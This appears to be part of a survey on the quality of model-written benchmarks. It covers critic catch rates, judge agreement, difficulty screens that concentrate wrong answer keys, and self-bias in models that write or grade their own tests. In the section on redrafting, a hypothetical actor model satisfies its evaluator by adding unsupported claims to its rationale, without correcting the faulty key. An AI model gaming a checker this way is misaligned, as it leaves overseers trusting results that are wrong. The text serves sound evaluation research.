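BenchMaker has the model that wrote an item answer the question several times, then compares the most common answer with the key. If they differ, the model compares the reasoning behind each and decides which answer to keep. This works well for finding careless slips, which vary from one attempt to the next. But if the model misreads a question in nine attempts out of ten, the vote will almost always confirm the misreading.

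### Catch rates checked against people

The critic in *DKL* kept only question-answer pairs that it scored 10 out of 10. To test it, experts rated 100 pairs, 50 from each of two technical manuals, with three experts per pair. They judged 24 ill-formed, meaning that the question or key was vague, incomplete or unclear out of context. The critic removed 17 of these 24 (about 71%). With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 51% to 85%.

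*DKL* doesn't report how often the critic rejected sound pairs, but this rate can be estimated from the paper's other figures. The critic removed 26% of the first full set. If 18% of that set was ill-formed, as in the experts' sample, and the critic caught 71% of those pairs, then the ill-formed pairs it removed made up about 13% of the set. The rest of the removed pairs must be ones the experts would have accepted, about 17% of all the sound pairs. The same calculation for the second set gives about 15%. On these estimates, the critic reduced the share of ill-formed pairs from 18% to 7% in the first set and from 30% to 13% in the second.

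The 71% applies mainly to wording faults. The experts saw the question, the key and a model's answer, but not the source passage, and "ill-formed" did not cover a clear question with a wrong key. The critic may have been much worse at finding wrong keys.

The model judge found three of the six defective items in BenchMaker's hand-checked sample, all of which had already passed BenchMaker's own checks. Six items are too few to estimate a reliable catch rate, but the result suggests that a second filter can catch defects that the first one missed.

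*LocalBench*, the test of knowledge about American counties, filters its news and Reddit items with a version of GPT-4o mini trained on 473 human-labelled examples. The filter checks nine criteria, including whether the question has a single factual answer and whether it is tied to a place. Two people then labelled 500 randomly chosen items, and the filter's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.94 against their labels.

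F1 combines two quantities, precision and recall. If "positive" means defective, recall is the catch rate and precision is the share of rejected items that really are defective:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On that reading, an F1 of 0.94 requires a catch rate of at least 89%. But if "positive" means sound, a filter that catches nothing can score just as high. Suppose 90% of the items are sound and the filter accepts everything. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 90%, and its F1 is 0.95. Builders should report the catch rate and the false rejection rate separately.

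Schmidt reports that o3, the separate verifier in *ActuBench*, rejected three in five drafts. This doesn't show what share of the defective drafts o3 caught, but it does imply that either the actor wrote many defective actuarial questions or o3 rejected many sound ones. If o3 flagged no more than 10% of the sound drafts, at least 56% of all drafts must have been defective. If only 20% were defective, o3 must have flagged at least half of the sound ones.

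### Redrafting rejected items

About 95% of the news and Reddit items in *LocalBench* passed its loop of comments and retries, and the researchers dropped the rest. Whether such a loop makes a benchmark cleaner depends on what the actor does with the comments.

Suppose first that the actor ignores the feedback and writes a fresh draft each time. In the example with 1,000 drafts, the evaluator rejects 220. If 20% of the 220 new drafts are defective, as before, about 13 defective and 158 sound ones pass, which is again a defect rate of 7.7%. Further rounds of independent redrafting replace more of the rejected drafts but leave the set's defect rate unchanged.

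In practice the rate would probably rise a little, because the evaluator is more likely to reject items from difficult passages, and a second draft from the same passage is more likely than average to be defective. BenchMaker's loop is fairly close to this case, because the model checks its work after each step and restarts the item if it finds an error.

The evaluator's comments can improve on this if the actor uses them to correct real faults. Of the 220 rejected drafts, 140 are defective and 80 are sound. If the actor repairs all 140 and keeps the other 80 sound, the finished set has 60 defective items in 1,000, or 6%.

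But the actor only has to satisfy the evaluator. Suppose the question is "How tall is the dam?", the key is 58 metres, and the evaluator objects that the passage gives only the 8 metres added in 1987. The actor could fix the item by asking about the 8 metres instead. It could also add to its rationale that the dam was originally 50 metres tall. If the evaluator accepts that, the item passes with a key that the passage still doesn't support.

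Feedback can also spoil a correct item. Suppose an evaluator misreads "present height" as referring to the original construction and rejects the correct key, 1987. If the actor then changes the key to 1962, the evaluator will accept the item with a wrong key.

If all 220 rejected drafts pass after revision, the defect rate rises above 7.7% once more than 17 of the revised drafts are defective. Suppose the actor repairs 80% of the 140 defective drafts and introduces defects into 10% of the 80 sound ones. That adds 28 and 8 defective items to the 60 that the evaluator missed at the start. The finished set then has a defect rate of 9.6%, although every item has passed the evaluator.

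Roughly 45% of the items in *ActuBench*'s pool passed only after the actor revised them using o3's feedback. The pass rate doesn't show which revisions fixed the question and which only led o3 to accept it. People could find out by checking a sample of the revised items separately from those that passed the first time.

### Longer analyses and lower scores

A critic's score can depend on features of an item unrelated to its quality. Yuan and colleagues tested this on the human-written problems in MATH, which they assumed were sound. They had Alibaba's Qwen-Plus score each item from 0 to 1 for faithfulness (whether the question is clear and the key is correct) and for alignment (whether the item tests the intended ability). If every item was sound, neither score should have depended on the problem's difficulty or length.

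Harder and longer problems tended to get lower scores for faithfulness and higher scores for alignment. The effect seemed to come from the length of the judge's analysis. Hard problems tend to be longer, so the judge writes more about them, which gives it more chances to make a mistake and mark down a sound item. A long analysis is also more likely to mention words connected with the intended ability, which may explain the higher alignment scores.

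When the researchers held the length of the analysis constant, neither difficulty nor problem length had a significant relation to the scores. They found similar results with GPT-4o mini as the judge. To correct for the effect when comparing benchmark generators, they fit this equation:

average score = generator's corrected score + b × length of the judge's analysis + error

Here b is the change in score that goes with each extra unit of length. The correction is reasonable if all the MATH items are sound. But hard problems may have more wrong answer keys, and a judge that finds a real fault needs more words to explain it. In that case some of the low scores are deserved, and the correction removes some of the evidence of real faults along with the bias.

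Yuan and colleagues used the corrected scores to measure how much BenchMaker's checks improved its mathematics items. Checking each step raised the faithfulness score from 0.62 to 0.92, and comparing conflicting answers raised it to 1.02. Human-written items score 1 by definition, so a score of 1.02 would make the generated items better than a set the researchers assumed to be faultless. The score is useful for comparing versions of the pipeline, but it isn't the share of sound items. It also can't reveal errors that Qwen-Plus shares with GPT-4o mini, which wrote the items.

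A pipeline that applies a cut-off to uncorrected scores will discard too many long problems. Suppose a set has 400 short and 400 long problems, all sound, and the critic rejects 5% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones. The finished set has 380 short problems and 320 long ones. It has lost 100 sound problems, 80 of them long, and the benchmark covers less of the material that needs lengthy reasoning.

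### When judges agree with each other

Some builders report how well two model judges agree instead of comparing either one with human judges. Agreement measures consistency, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. If 20 of 100 items are defective, two judges with the same blind spots could both accept all 20 and reject the same 10 sound items. They would agree on every verdict without catching any of the defects.

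*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds data analysis tasks for scientific AI agents. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote a set of tasks. The same two models then scored these tasks and human-written ones from 1 to 5 on three criteria. They ranked the tasks in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.74 for verifiability (whether a task has one clear answer that can be checked), 0.84 for scientific usefulness and 0.87 for suitability as a test of agents. Both gave the generated tasks higher average scores than the human-written ones in all three fields tested.

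The researchers take this agreement as support for their quality ratings. It makes it less likely that the ratings reflect one model's taste, but both judges might prefer the same style of task, which would also raise the correlation. The judges received the question and data files but not the answer key, so a wrong key would not affect their scores.

A rank correlation also ignores differences in how strict the judges are. For the biology tasks that Opus 4.8 wrote, Opus gave an average verifiability score of 3.47 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 2.71. A pipeline with a cut-off of 3 could keep very different sets of tasks depending on which judge it used.

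*MemoryDocDataSet* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write the questions and then act as both judges. The benchmark has 1,000 questions about invented conversations and real court documents, divided into 50 scenarios. Under strict instructions, the model had to flag any answer that the evidence did not clearly support. Under lenient instructions, it had to accept any answer consistent with a reasonable reading. The researchers measured agreement between the two sets of judgments with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and has a maximum of 1. The median kappa across the scenarios was 0.634.

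The strict judge accepted only about 40% of the questions and the lenient one about 55%, but the researchers released all 1,000. Either the lenient verdicts are right and nearly half of the benchmark is defective, or they are wrong and the judge is too unreliable to support any claim about quality. The kappa value is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is true. Elsewhere the paper gives the lenient acceptance rate as 67%, but that appears to be a simple average of the rates for three types of question. Weighting them by the number of questions gives 52%.

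The difference in strictness limits how high kappa can be. With acceptance rates of 40% and 55%, two judges agree by chance on 49% of items. They can agree on at most 85%, when the lenient judge accepts everything the strict one does. That gives a maximum kappa of 0.71, so the reported median is close to the limit. The two sets of instructions apparently produced the same assessment with different cut-offs, as one would expect from a single model.

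Xie and colleagues published the kappa value for each scenario so that users can apply their own quality filters. A high value would be a poor reason to keep a scenario, because kappa would be a perfect 1 even if both judges rejected the same 15 of its 20 questions.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, one of them must be wrong. The strict judge accepted 40% of the questions and the lenient judge accepted 55%, so they disagreed on at least 15%, and their error rates must add up to at least 15%. Their agreement on the other questions puts no upper limit on either error rate.

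## Difficulty: hard questions and broken questions

An item's difficulty is the share of tested models that fail it. If 9 of 12 models fail, the difficulty is 0.75. A model fails when its answer doesn't match the key, so a wrong key raises difficulty just as a hard question does. If the key for the dam item is 1962 instead of 1987, every model that reads the passage correctly will fail, and the item will look extremely hard.

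### Keeping the items that a model fails

When a test is close to saturation, builders often run a strong model on a pool of candidate items and keep only those it fails. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are defective. The model answers 90% of the 950 sound items correctly and matches the answer key on 10% of the defective ones, so it fails 95 sound items and 45 defective ones. The builder keeps these 140 items, of which 32% are defective, compared with 5% of the original pool.

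This screen has a catch rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 90%, so it multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.9/0.1, or nine. A better model leaves an even higher share of defective items. If it answers 98% of the sound items correctly, it fails only 19 of them, and 45 of the 64 items left are defective, or 70%. Filters against leakage also raise the share of defective items.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each have one label. Annotators have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could apply a failure screen and count the wrong labels among the images it kept. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 28% among images that ResNet-50, a common classifier, gets wrong. All 66 classifiers in the main group failed on 1,892 images. Of those that the annotators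 could settle, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object, which is what a builder hopes to find.

These counts imply that the strictest screen kept only about a fifth of the wrong labels, because at least one classifier agreed with each of the others. But it kept less than 2% of the correct labels. More accurate classifiers can raise the share of wrong labels among those kept even further. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, 0.8% of the labels are wrong. The strictest screens using Guo's more accurate CIFAR classifiers left between 13 and 36 pictures, and about half of those had wrong labels.

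Some of the difficulty is real. Guo tested 36 other models on the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers failed. The models scored 22% on these images, and 44% on the 444 images that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Part of that improvement comes from leaving out cluttered scenes as well as wrong labels.

Programming benchmarks have the same problem. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that failed all of those tasks could score no more than about 84%. OpenAI encouraged developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated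 in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems in every set at least once in four attempts. In many of the faulty items, the model's solution was right and the reference solution was wrong.

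### When models agree against the key

Models' wrong answers can help separate hard items from defective ones. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, found 107 that all twelve of its models missed, and describes three of them. One refers to a figure that is not in the dataset. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the keyed answer was to check the pulse. In the third, a typing error had garbled the keyed option. In all three cases, the models agreed on an answer other than the key. No clinician reviewed the 107 questions, so the study recommends them for review and does not count them as errors.

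When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that doesn't prove the key is wrong. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), researchers ran 16 model configurations three times on each problem. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of the 48 runs gave the same wrong value, and on one about water vapour, 21 runs left out the same term. A benchmark builder who replaced the key with the most common answer could have made a sound item defective. The researchers avoid this by using the textbook's printed answer wherever there is one.

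Items that nearly every model fails can also be unfair even when the answer key is right. Apart from the two wrong keys it found, *Beyond Accuracy* attributes near-zero scores on statistics exams to questions that were hard, depended on an image, or referred to other questions the model had not received. Another clue to whether items are broken is discrimination, which is how strongly success on an item is associated with success on the rest of the test. In *BenchBench* (2026), the model that wrote the fewest broken items also wrote the most discriminating ones.

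### BenchMaker's measure of difficulty

Yuan and colleagues found that asking the actor for hard items, a possible alternative to failure screens, had almost no effect on real difficulty. They tested GPT-4o mini on questions like those in MMLU-Pro, requesting difficulty levels from 1 to 10 and measuring real difficulty as the average error rate of a set of models. The rank correlation between requested and real difficulty was 0.021. When the actor rated its finished items instead, the correlation between its ratings and real difficulty was only 0.089.

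The researchers then had the actor take its own test. It answered each question several times, and they counted how often its answers differed from the key:

β = attempts that disagree with the key / all attempts

The correlation between β and real difficulty was 0.415. A model has to work through a question to answer it, but it can rate the question's difficulty from an impression alone.

But BenchMaker also treats disagreement with the key as a sign that the key is wrong. If it checks such an item and keeps a wrong key, the item still has a high β, so BenchMaker labels it as hard.

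Wrong keys can also inflate the correlation, because β and the real difficulty both depend on the same key. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and both measures rate all 100 as hard. Of the other 900, β rates 20% as hard and 30% are hard for the tested models, with no correlation between the two. The correlation over the whole set is still 0.23. But wrong keys probably aren't the main explanation for BenchMaker's result, because on items like those in MATH, β had a correlation of 0.403 with real difficulty after the pipeline had corrected many of the keys.

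The MATH experiments also show how the error rate on the hardest fifth of items changed as the researchers added each step. Faithfulness here is the model judge's corrected score.

| Version | Faithfulness | Error rate on the hardest items |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checks | 0.623 | 0.628 |
| With a check at each step | 0.924 | 0.557 |
| With a comparison of conflicting answers | 1.019 | 0.515 |
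| With hard items as examples for new ones | 0.994 | 0.683 |
| With strategies for writing hard items | 0.930 | 0.768 |
| Human-written MATH | 1.000 | 0.752 |

The two checks cut the tested models' error rate from 0.628 to 0.515. Yuan and colleagues suggest that wrong answer keys had made the models look worse than they were. That is likely, but the checks could also lower the error rate by discarding sound items that the actor finds hard to verify, or by replacing correct keys with mistakes that the tested models share.

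The last two steps raised the error rate by 25 points while faithfulness fell by 0.089. To produce harder items, the pipeline picks existing ones with a high β and prompts the actor to write something more difficult, so an item with a wrong key can become an example for later ones. Defects may explain little or most of the extra difficulty, depending on how they are distributed. If the fall in faithfulness means nine more defective items in every hundred, and models fail 95% of them, defects spread evenly would explain about 4 of the 25 points. If they were all in the hardest fifth, they would make up nearly half of it and explain about 19 points. The researchers' hand check of 80 random items is too small to show how the defects are distributed, since only about 16 of those items would come from the hardest fifth.

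Newer models also judge difficulty poorly. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked several to label the difficulty of items from a large reading and writing test. They did worse than ConvBERT, a much smaller language model, and all had trouble with hard items. GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty, perhaps because most of the items were easy for it. Difficulty for models is a poor guide to difficulty for people. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that students sometimes score lower on model-written items even when experts rate those items highly.

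### Valid but easier: CondaQA and DROP

Gill, Ravichander and Marasovic (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tried to measure difficulty after removing defects. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests negation and pairs each question with a passage and three edited copies of it. One copy rewords the negation, one changes what it applies to, and one removes it. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, and some of its questions have an edited version that needs different reasoning steps.

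One of the researchers first judged the new items against the original writing guidelines. Then 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students compared new and old items in random order. They accepted 64.5% of the model-written CondaQA questions and 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, they accepted 81.2% of the model-written questions and 78.1% of the human-written ones. The model's edits to DROP questions were weaker. The 16 reviewers accepted 78.1% of them, compared with 84.4% of the human edits, and the researcher accepted only 53.1% of the model's edits.

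For the difficulty test, the team used only new items that the researcher had judged valid. Three crowdworkers answered each question, and it stayed in the set if at least two agreed. The team then tested five models on both versions. CondaQA scores are the percentage of correct answers, and DROP scores measure word overlap between the answer and the key.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human | DROP, model-written |
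|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models scored higher on the model-written items, by an average of 6.8 points on CondaQA and 20.8 on DROP. Under a stricter measure, a model gets credit only if it answers a question correctly for all four passages. By that measure, three models did better on the model-written CondaQA, Qwen did about the same, and Llama fell from 51.2% to 36.4%. On DROP, where a model had to get both a question and its edited version right, all five did better on the model-written items, by 2 to 28 points.

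The gap on DROP is probably much smaller than the one in the table, because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 other questions from the original test, only 1.7 points below its score on the new items. With larger sets of original questions and slightly different prompting, the gap is 6.6 points for o3-mini and 3.7 for Llama. The CondaQA result holds up better under the same comparison, with gaps of 11.6 points for o3-mini and 3.6 for Llama. But there were only 59 new CondaQA questions, so each score on them has a margin of error of about 10 points.

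Another weakness of the comparison is that the team removed ambiguous questions only from the model-written versions. DROP was one of the three reading tests in which Vendrow and colleagues found many faults, so some of the extra difficulty in the human-written questions may come from defects.

Style probably explains some of the rest. The human-written CondaQA questions average 27 words, and the model's average 18. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* also suggests that splitting the writing into small, checked steps may have made the items easier, though the model needed those steps to produce valid items.

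### Have stronger actors closed the gap?

A direct test would repeat this comparison with a current model as the actor. The best indirect evidence comes from *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.5 to write harder versions of Korean exam questions. Each new question requires the same knowledge as the original but makes that knowledge harder to apply. The test-taker may have to decide whether a rule covers a particular case, or which of two competing rules applies.

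Almost all of the original questions had been answered incorrectly by at least two of three Korean models. Even so, GPT-5-nano, a far weaker model than GPT-5.5, answered 61% of the 1,964 first drafts correctly, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Similarly, in BenchMaker, replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-4o raised the error rate on the hardest MATH-style items only from 0.768 to 0.779.

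Asking a stronger actor for hard questions evidently doesn't ensure that it writes them. Screening makes more difference. On the finished KLEAR questions that involve competing rules, the three Korean models averaged 37%, compared with 60% on existing exam questions of that kind. GPT-6.1 Sol still got 92% of the whole set right.

### Screening with a weak model or with human review

KLEAR's automatic stage accepts a draft only if GPT-5-nano answers it incorrectly and GPT-5.5, now acting as auditor, approves it on all eleven points of a rubric. Among other things, the rubric covers whether the answer key is correct, whether there is only one right answer, and whether there are shortcuts to it. A rejected draft gets one revision. If GPT-5-nano answered it correctly, GPT-5.5 has to find and remove the shortcut that a weaker model might have used.

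Of the 627 first drafts that passed the rubric, nano failed 294 (47%). Keeping only those 294 can have raised the defect rate by a factor of 2.1 at most, and only if nano failed every defective item. The auditor found wrong keys in about 24 first drafts. Revision fixed nearly all of them but introduced 34 new wrong keys, which the auditor then had to catch in a second check.

In the end, 623 drafts passed the automatic stage. Human annotators checked 301 of them and found a fault in 49, or 16.3%. Most of these would not count as defective in the sense used here, since the most common complaint was awkward Korean. Only six items, or 2%, had a key that the recorded knowledge and the facts of the case did not fully support. The share of wrong keys could be higher, because the annotators checked the keys against knowledge that GPT-5.5 had compiled, not against an outside source. GPT-6.1 Sol scored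 92%, which suggests that no more than about 8% of the keys are wrong, unless it makes some of the same mistakes as GPT-5.5. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise the 49 faulty items and kept the 35 that then passed a new human check.

*ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) uses model failures to select questions for human review. In this benchmark, models must match photographs, floor plans and other drawings of the same building. A program, not a language model, assembles the questions from property listings and architects' project pages, and takes the answer key from the record of which images belong together. Four models tried 2,200 questions, and two researchers reviewed the 1,013 that at most two models had answered correctly. Both researchers had to agree that a question was solvable and had one right answer.

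| Screening models that were right | Questions reviewed | Questions kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 147 | 33 | 22% |
| 1 of 4 | 256 | 77 | 30% |
| 2 of 4 | 610 | 244 | 40% |

The researchers kept a smaller share of the questions that every model had failed than of any other group, as one would expect if more of those questions were defective. The table doesn't show the defect rate, because the researchers also dropped questions to balance the types of task. They could also see how many models had answered each question correctly, which may have made them more suspicious of the hardest group.

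Parikh and García del Castillo y López then tested models that had not been used in the screening. These scored 29% on the first group, 41% on the second and 59% on the third. The difficulty was therefore not specific to the four screening models, but a wrong answer key would lower new models' scores too. They also note that, for every question, at least one of the 25 models tested chose the keyed answer. This is weak evidence that all the questions are solvable, because at least one of 25 models guessing at random among four options would almost certainly match the key. The main evidence that the questions are sound comes from the two reviewers.

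The next table shows what each kind of check would do in the example with 1,000 items, using assumed rates. The weak model answers 60% of sound items correctly, about the same share as nano, and the strong model answers 90% correctly. Each matches 10% of the defective keys. The rubric rejects 70% of defective items and 10% of sound ones, and the human reviewers reject 90% of defective items and 5% of sound ones.

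| Items kept | Defect rate before checking | After a model's rubric | After human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| The 425 that the weak model fails | 11% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| The 140 that the strong model fails | 32% | 14% | 4.7% |

A weak screening model raises the share of defective items less, because it also fails many sound ones. With a strong model, reviewers have to catch about nine in ten defective items to bring that share back to the original 5%. But they have only 140 items to read, so they can check each one carefully.

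Two successors to ImageNet show how much the quality of that check matters. For ImageNet-A, annotators selected clear pictures of single objects from photographs that a classifier had misclassified. Guo had one annotator relabel 200 of these pictures. Of the 140 that the annotator could decide, 10% had a wrong label, about the same as in ImageNet. For ImageNet-Hard, 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed after the screen, but 32% of its ImageNet photographs that Guo could check still had no correct label.

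## Self-bias: when a benchmark favours the model that wrote it

Self-bias is the advantage a model gains on a benchmark that it wrote, labelled or graded itself. Most models lose a point when the key is wrong, but the model that wrote the key can gain one. Suppose the actor misreads "present height" in the dam question and records 1962 as the key. If the same model later takes the test, it will probably misread the phrase again, answer 1962 and get the point.

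The advantage can come from the questions, the answer keys or the grading. A model may choose topics it knows well, or word questions in a style it understands better than other models do. It may make a mistake in the answer key and repeat it when tested, as in the dam example. If it also grades free-text answers, it may give its own answers higher marks than they deserve. Multiple-choice tests avoid the grading problem but not the other two.

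The formula for observed accuracy, (1 − K)a + Kp, shows how much wrong keys can affect a ranking. Suppose 10% of the items have wrong keys (K = 0.10). Model A is right on 95% of the sound items and matches 5% of the wrong keys, so it scores 86%. Model B is right on only 90% of the sound items, but it wrote the keys and matches 80% of the wrong ones, so it scores 89% and ranks above Model A.

At these accuracies, B overtakes A once it matches more than half of the wrong keys. Fewer wrong keys would restore the correct order. If B still matches 80% of them, it leads only when K is above 6.25%. The hand check of BenchMaker's items found a defect rate of 7.5%.

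### Comparing a model's own test with a human one

The team behind BenchMaker has measured self-bias directly. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models each write a benchmark with BenchMaker and then take all seven. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Plus. Some of the benchmarks were harder than others, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average for a group of reference models:

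relative performance = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

A model that scores 66% when the reference models average 60% has a relative performance of 1.10. Self-bias is the difference between two such figures:

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own benchmark − relative performance on a human-written benchmark

The human-written benchmarks were MATH and MMLU-Pro. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these figures correspond to about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

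The averages don't show how widely self-bias varied between models. In mathematics, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a self-bias of 0.39, more than half of the total for all seven models. The other six averaged 0.056, and one of them, a DeepSeek model, did slightly worse on its own test.

The human-written baseline is also unreliable. A statistical check found signs that two of the seven models had been trained on the mathematics benchmark and four on the language-understanding benchmark. Memorization raises a model's score on the human-written test, which makes its self-bias look smaller. It also raises the reference average, which makes the other models' self-bias look larger. In language understanding, average self-bias was 0.010 for the four models with signs of such training and 0.120 for the other three, so the overall average of 0.058 is not typical of either group.

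Yuan and colleagues then estimated how much each source contributes. To measure style, they had the model reword the human-written questions and kept the human keys. To measure wrong keys, they kept the human questions and had the model supply the keys. To measure the choice of questions, they used the model's own questions with outside wording and keys. For this last measurement, they used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators because hand labelling was impractical on this scale.

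| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the questions | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Choice of questions | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Wrong keys | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Total, measured directly | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

According to the paper, wrong keys account for 67% of self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These are shares of the sum of the three parts, which exceeds the measured total by a third in mathematics and about a fifth in language understanding. The wrong-key figures may be too high, because the model had to label questions that people had chosen, whereas a model that writes its own questions can avoid the ones it finds hard to answer. The figures for the choice of questions may also be too high, since o3-mini probably makes some of the same mistakes as the models it labelled for.

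Still, wrong answer keys could plausibly produce most of an advantage this large. o3-mini judged 12.3% of the keys in the mathematics benchmarks to be wrong. A model would gain 6 points from those items if it matched its own wrong keys about 50 percentage points more often than the reference models do.

*SILENCER* also includes a proof that self-labelling raises accuracy on average. Suppose model A answers the dam question with 1987 nine times in ten and 1962 otherwise, while model B answers with 1987 twice in ten and 1962 otherwise. If A writes the key and then answers the question again, its answer matches the key 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). For B, the figure is 68%. An answer from one model matches a key from the other only 26% of the time. The two models therefore average 75% accuracy when each is graded against its own key, but 50.5% when the key comes from either model at random.

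The calculation doesn't use the true answer, so a model can benefit just by being consistent. But the proof is about the average for a group, and an individual model can score lower against its own keys than against another model's. For example, a model that answers 1987 six times in ten and 1962 four times would average 52% against its own keys, but 60% against keys from a model that always answers 1987.

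### SILENCER's remedies

Yuan and colleagues try to remove self-bias in four steps. First, each actor merges the topic lists that all the actors proposed into one, so the choice of questions depends less on any one model. A randomly chosen model then rewords each question. Next, the actor sees the other models' answers and reasoning and decides whether to revise its answer key. Finally, the researchers pool the benchmarks, taking more items from those whose model scores correlate more strongly with the pool's. They start with equal shares, recalculate them from these correlations, and repeat until they settle.

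The table shows self-bias at each stage, along with the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written benchmarks. The starting values differ from those above because these experiments average over many random selections of models.

| Version | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Correlation, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.682 |
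| With the first three steps | 0.100 | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.715 |
| With equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.922 | 0.008 | 0.795 |
| With weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.834 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating items, the full procedure reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens.

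Most of the improvement came from pooling. Revising the keys alone lowered self-bias in mathematics by only 0.010, which is surprising if wrong keys cause two-thirds of it. This is probably because the actor still makes the final decision on each key. The share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so most of the wrong keys remained.

Pooling seems to reduce self-bias largely by dilution. With three actors, each model wrote only a third of the pooled items, and its self-bias fell to 0.031, about a third of the 0.100 that remained after the first three steps. The items are as biased as before. Pooling also averages out other peculiarities of each actor's test, so the higher correlation with human benchmarks is not all due to lower self-bias.

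The weighting made almost no difference with three actors and only a small one with seven, where self-bias fell from 0.008 to 0.005. It also gives more weight to benchmarks that agree with the pool, so if most of the actors share an error, their benchmarks will reinforce one another.

### Models that write the test and grade it

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied models that both write and grade a test of translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each language. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks. Tied translations appear to share the better rank, which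 keeps the averages low.

| Translator | On Gemini's benchmark | On GPT-4.1's benchmark | On Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Claude came last on both of the others.

Here self-bias is a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model did better on its own. For Claude, this is 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550. The researchers measured the effect of the texts alone by replacing the grading model with MetricX-QE, an independent program that scores translations. They measured the effect of grading alone by having the models grade translations of human-written texts.

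| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Adding the grading role increased the bias of all three models, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1, grading alone produced more bias than both roles together, so the effects do not simply add up. The grading experiment used different texts, so the results cannot be compared exactly, but grading appears to be the larger source of bias in this task.

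The researchers attribute the bias in the texts to a lack of variety. A model that is weak in a language reuses a few patterns, so its texts resemble one another even when their topics differ. About 22% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeated the word "lurawinak" dozens of times, and Gemini translated it as an ordinary sentence about using phones for "various other activities". Gemini was somewhat better than the other two models at removing such repetition from translations of its own texts.

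To test this explanation, the researchers compared the 50 most similar texts by each model with the 50 most varied. Under the independent metric, the more varied texts reduced Gemini's bias from −0.240 to −0.170 and GPT-4.1's from −0.296 to −0.195, while Claude's went from −0.205 to slightly above zero. Variety helped less when the models did their own grading: Claude's bias went only from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Claude wrote none of the highly repetitive texts but had the largest bias when it did both the writing and the grading.

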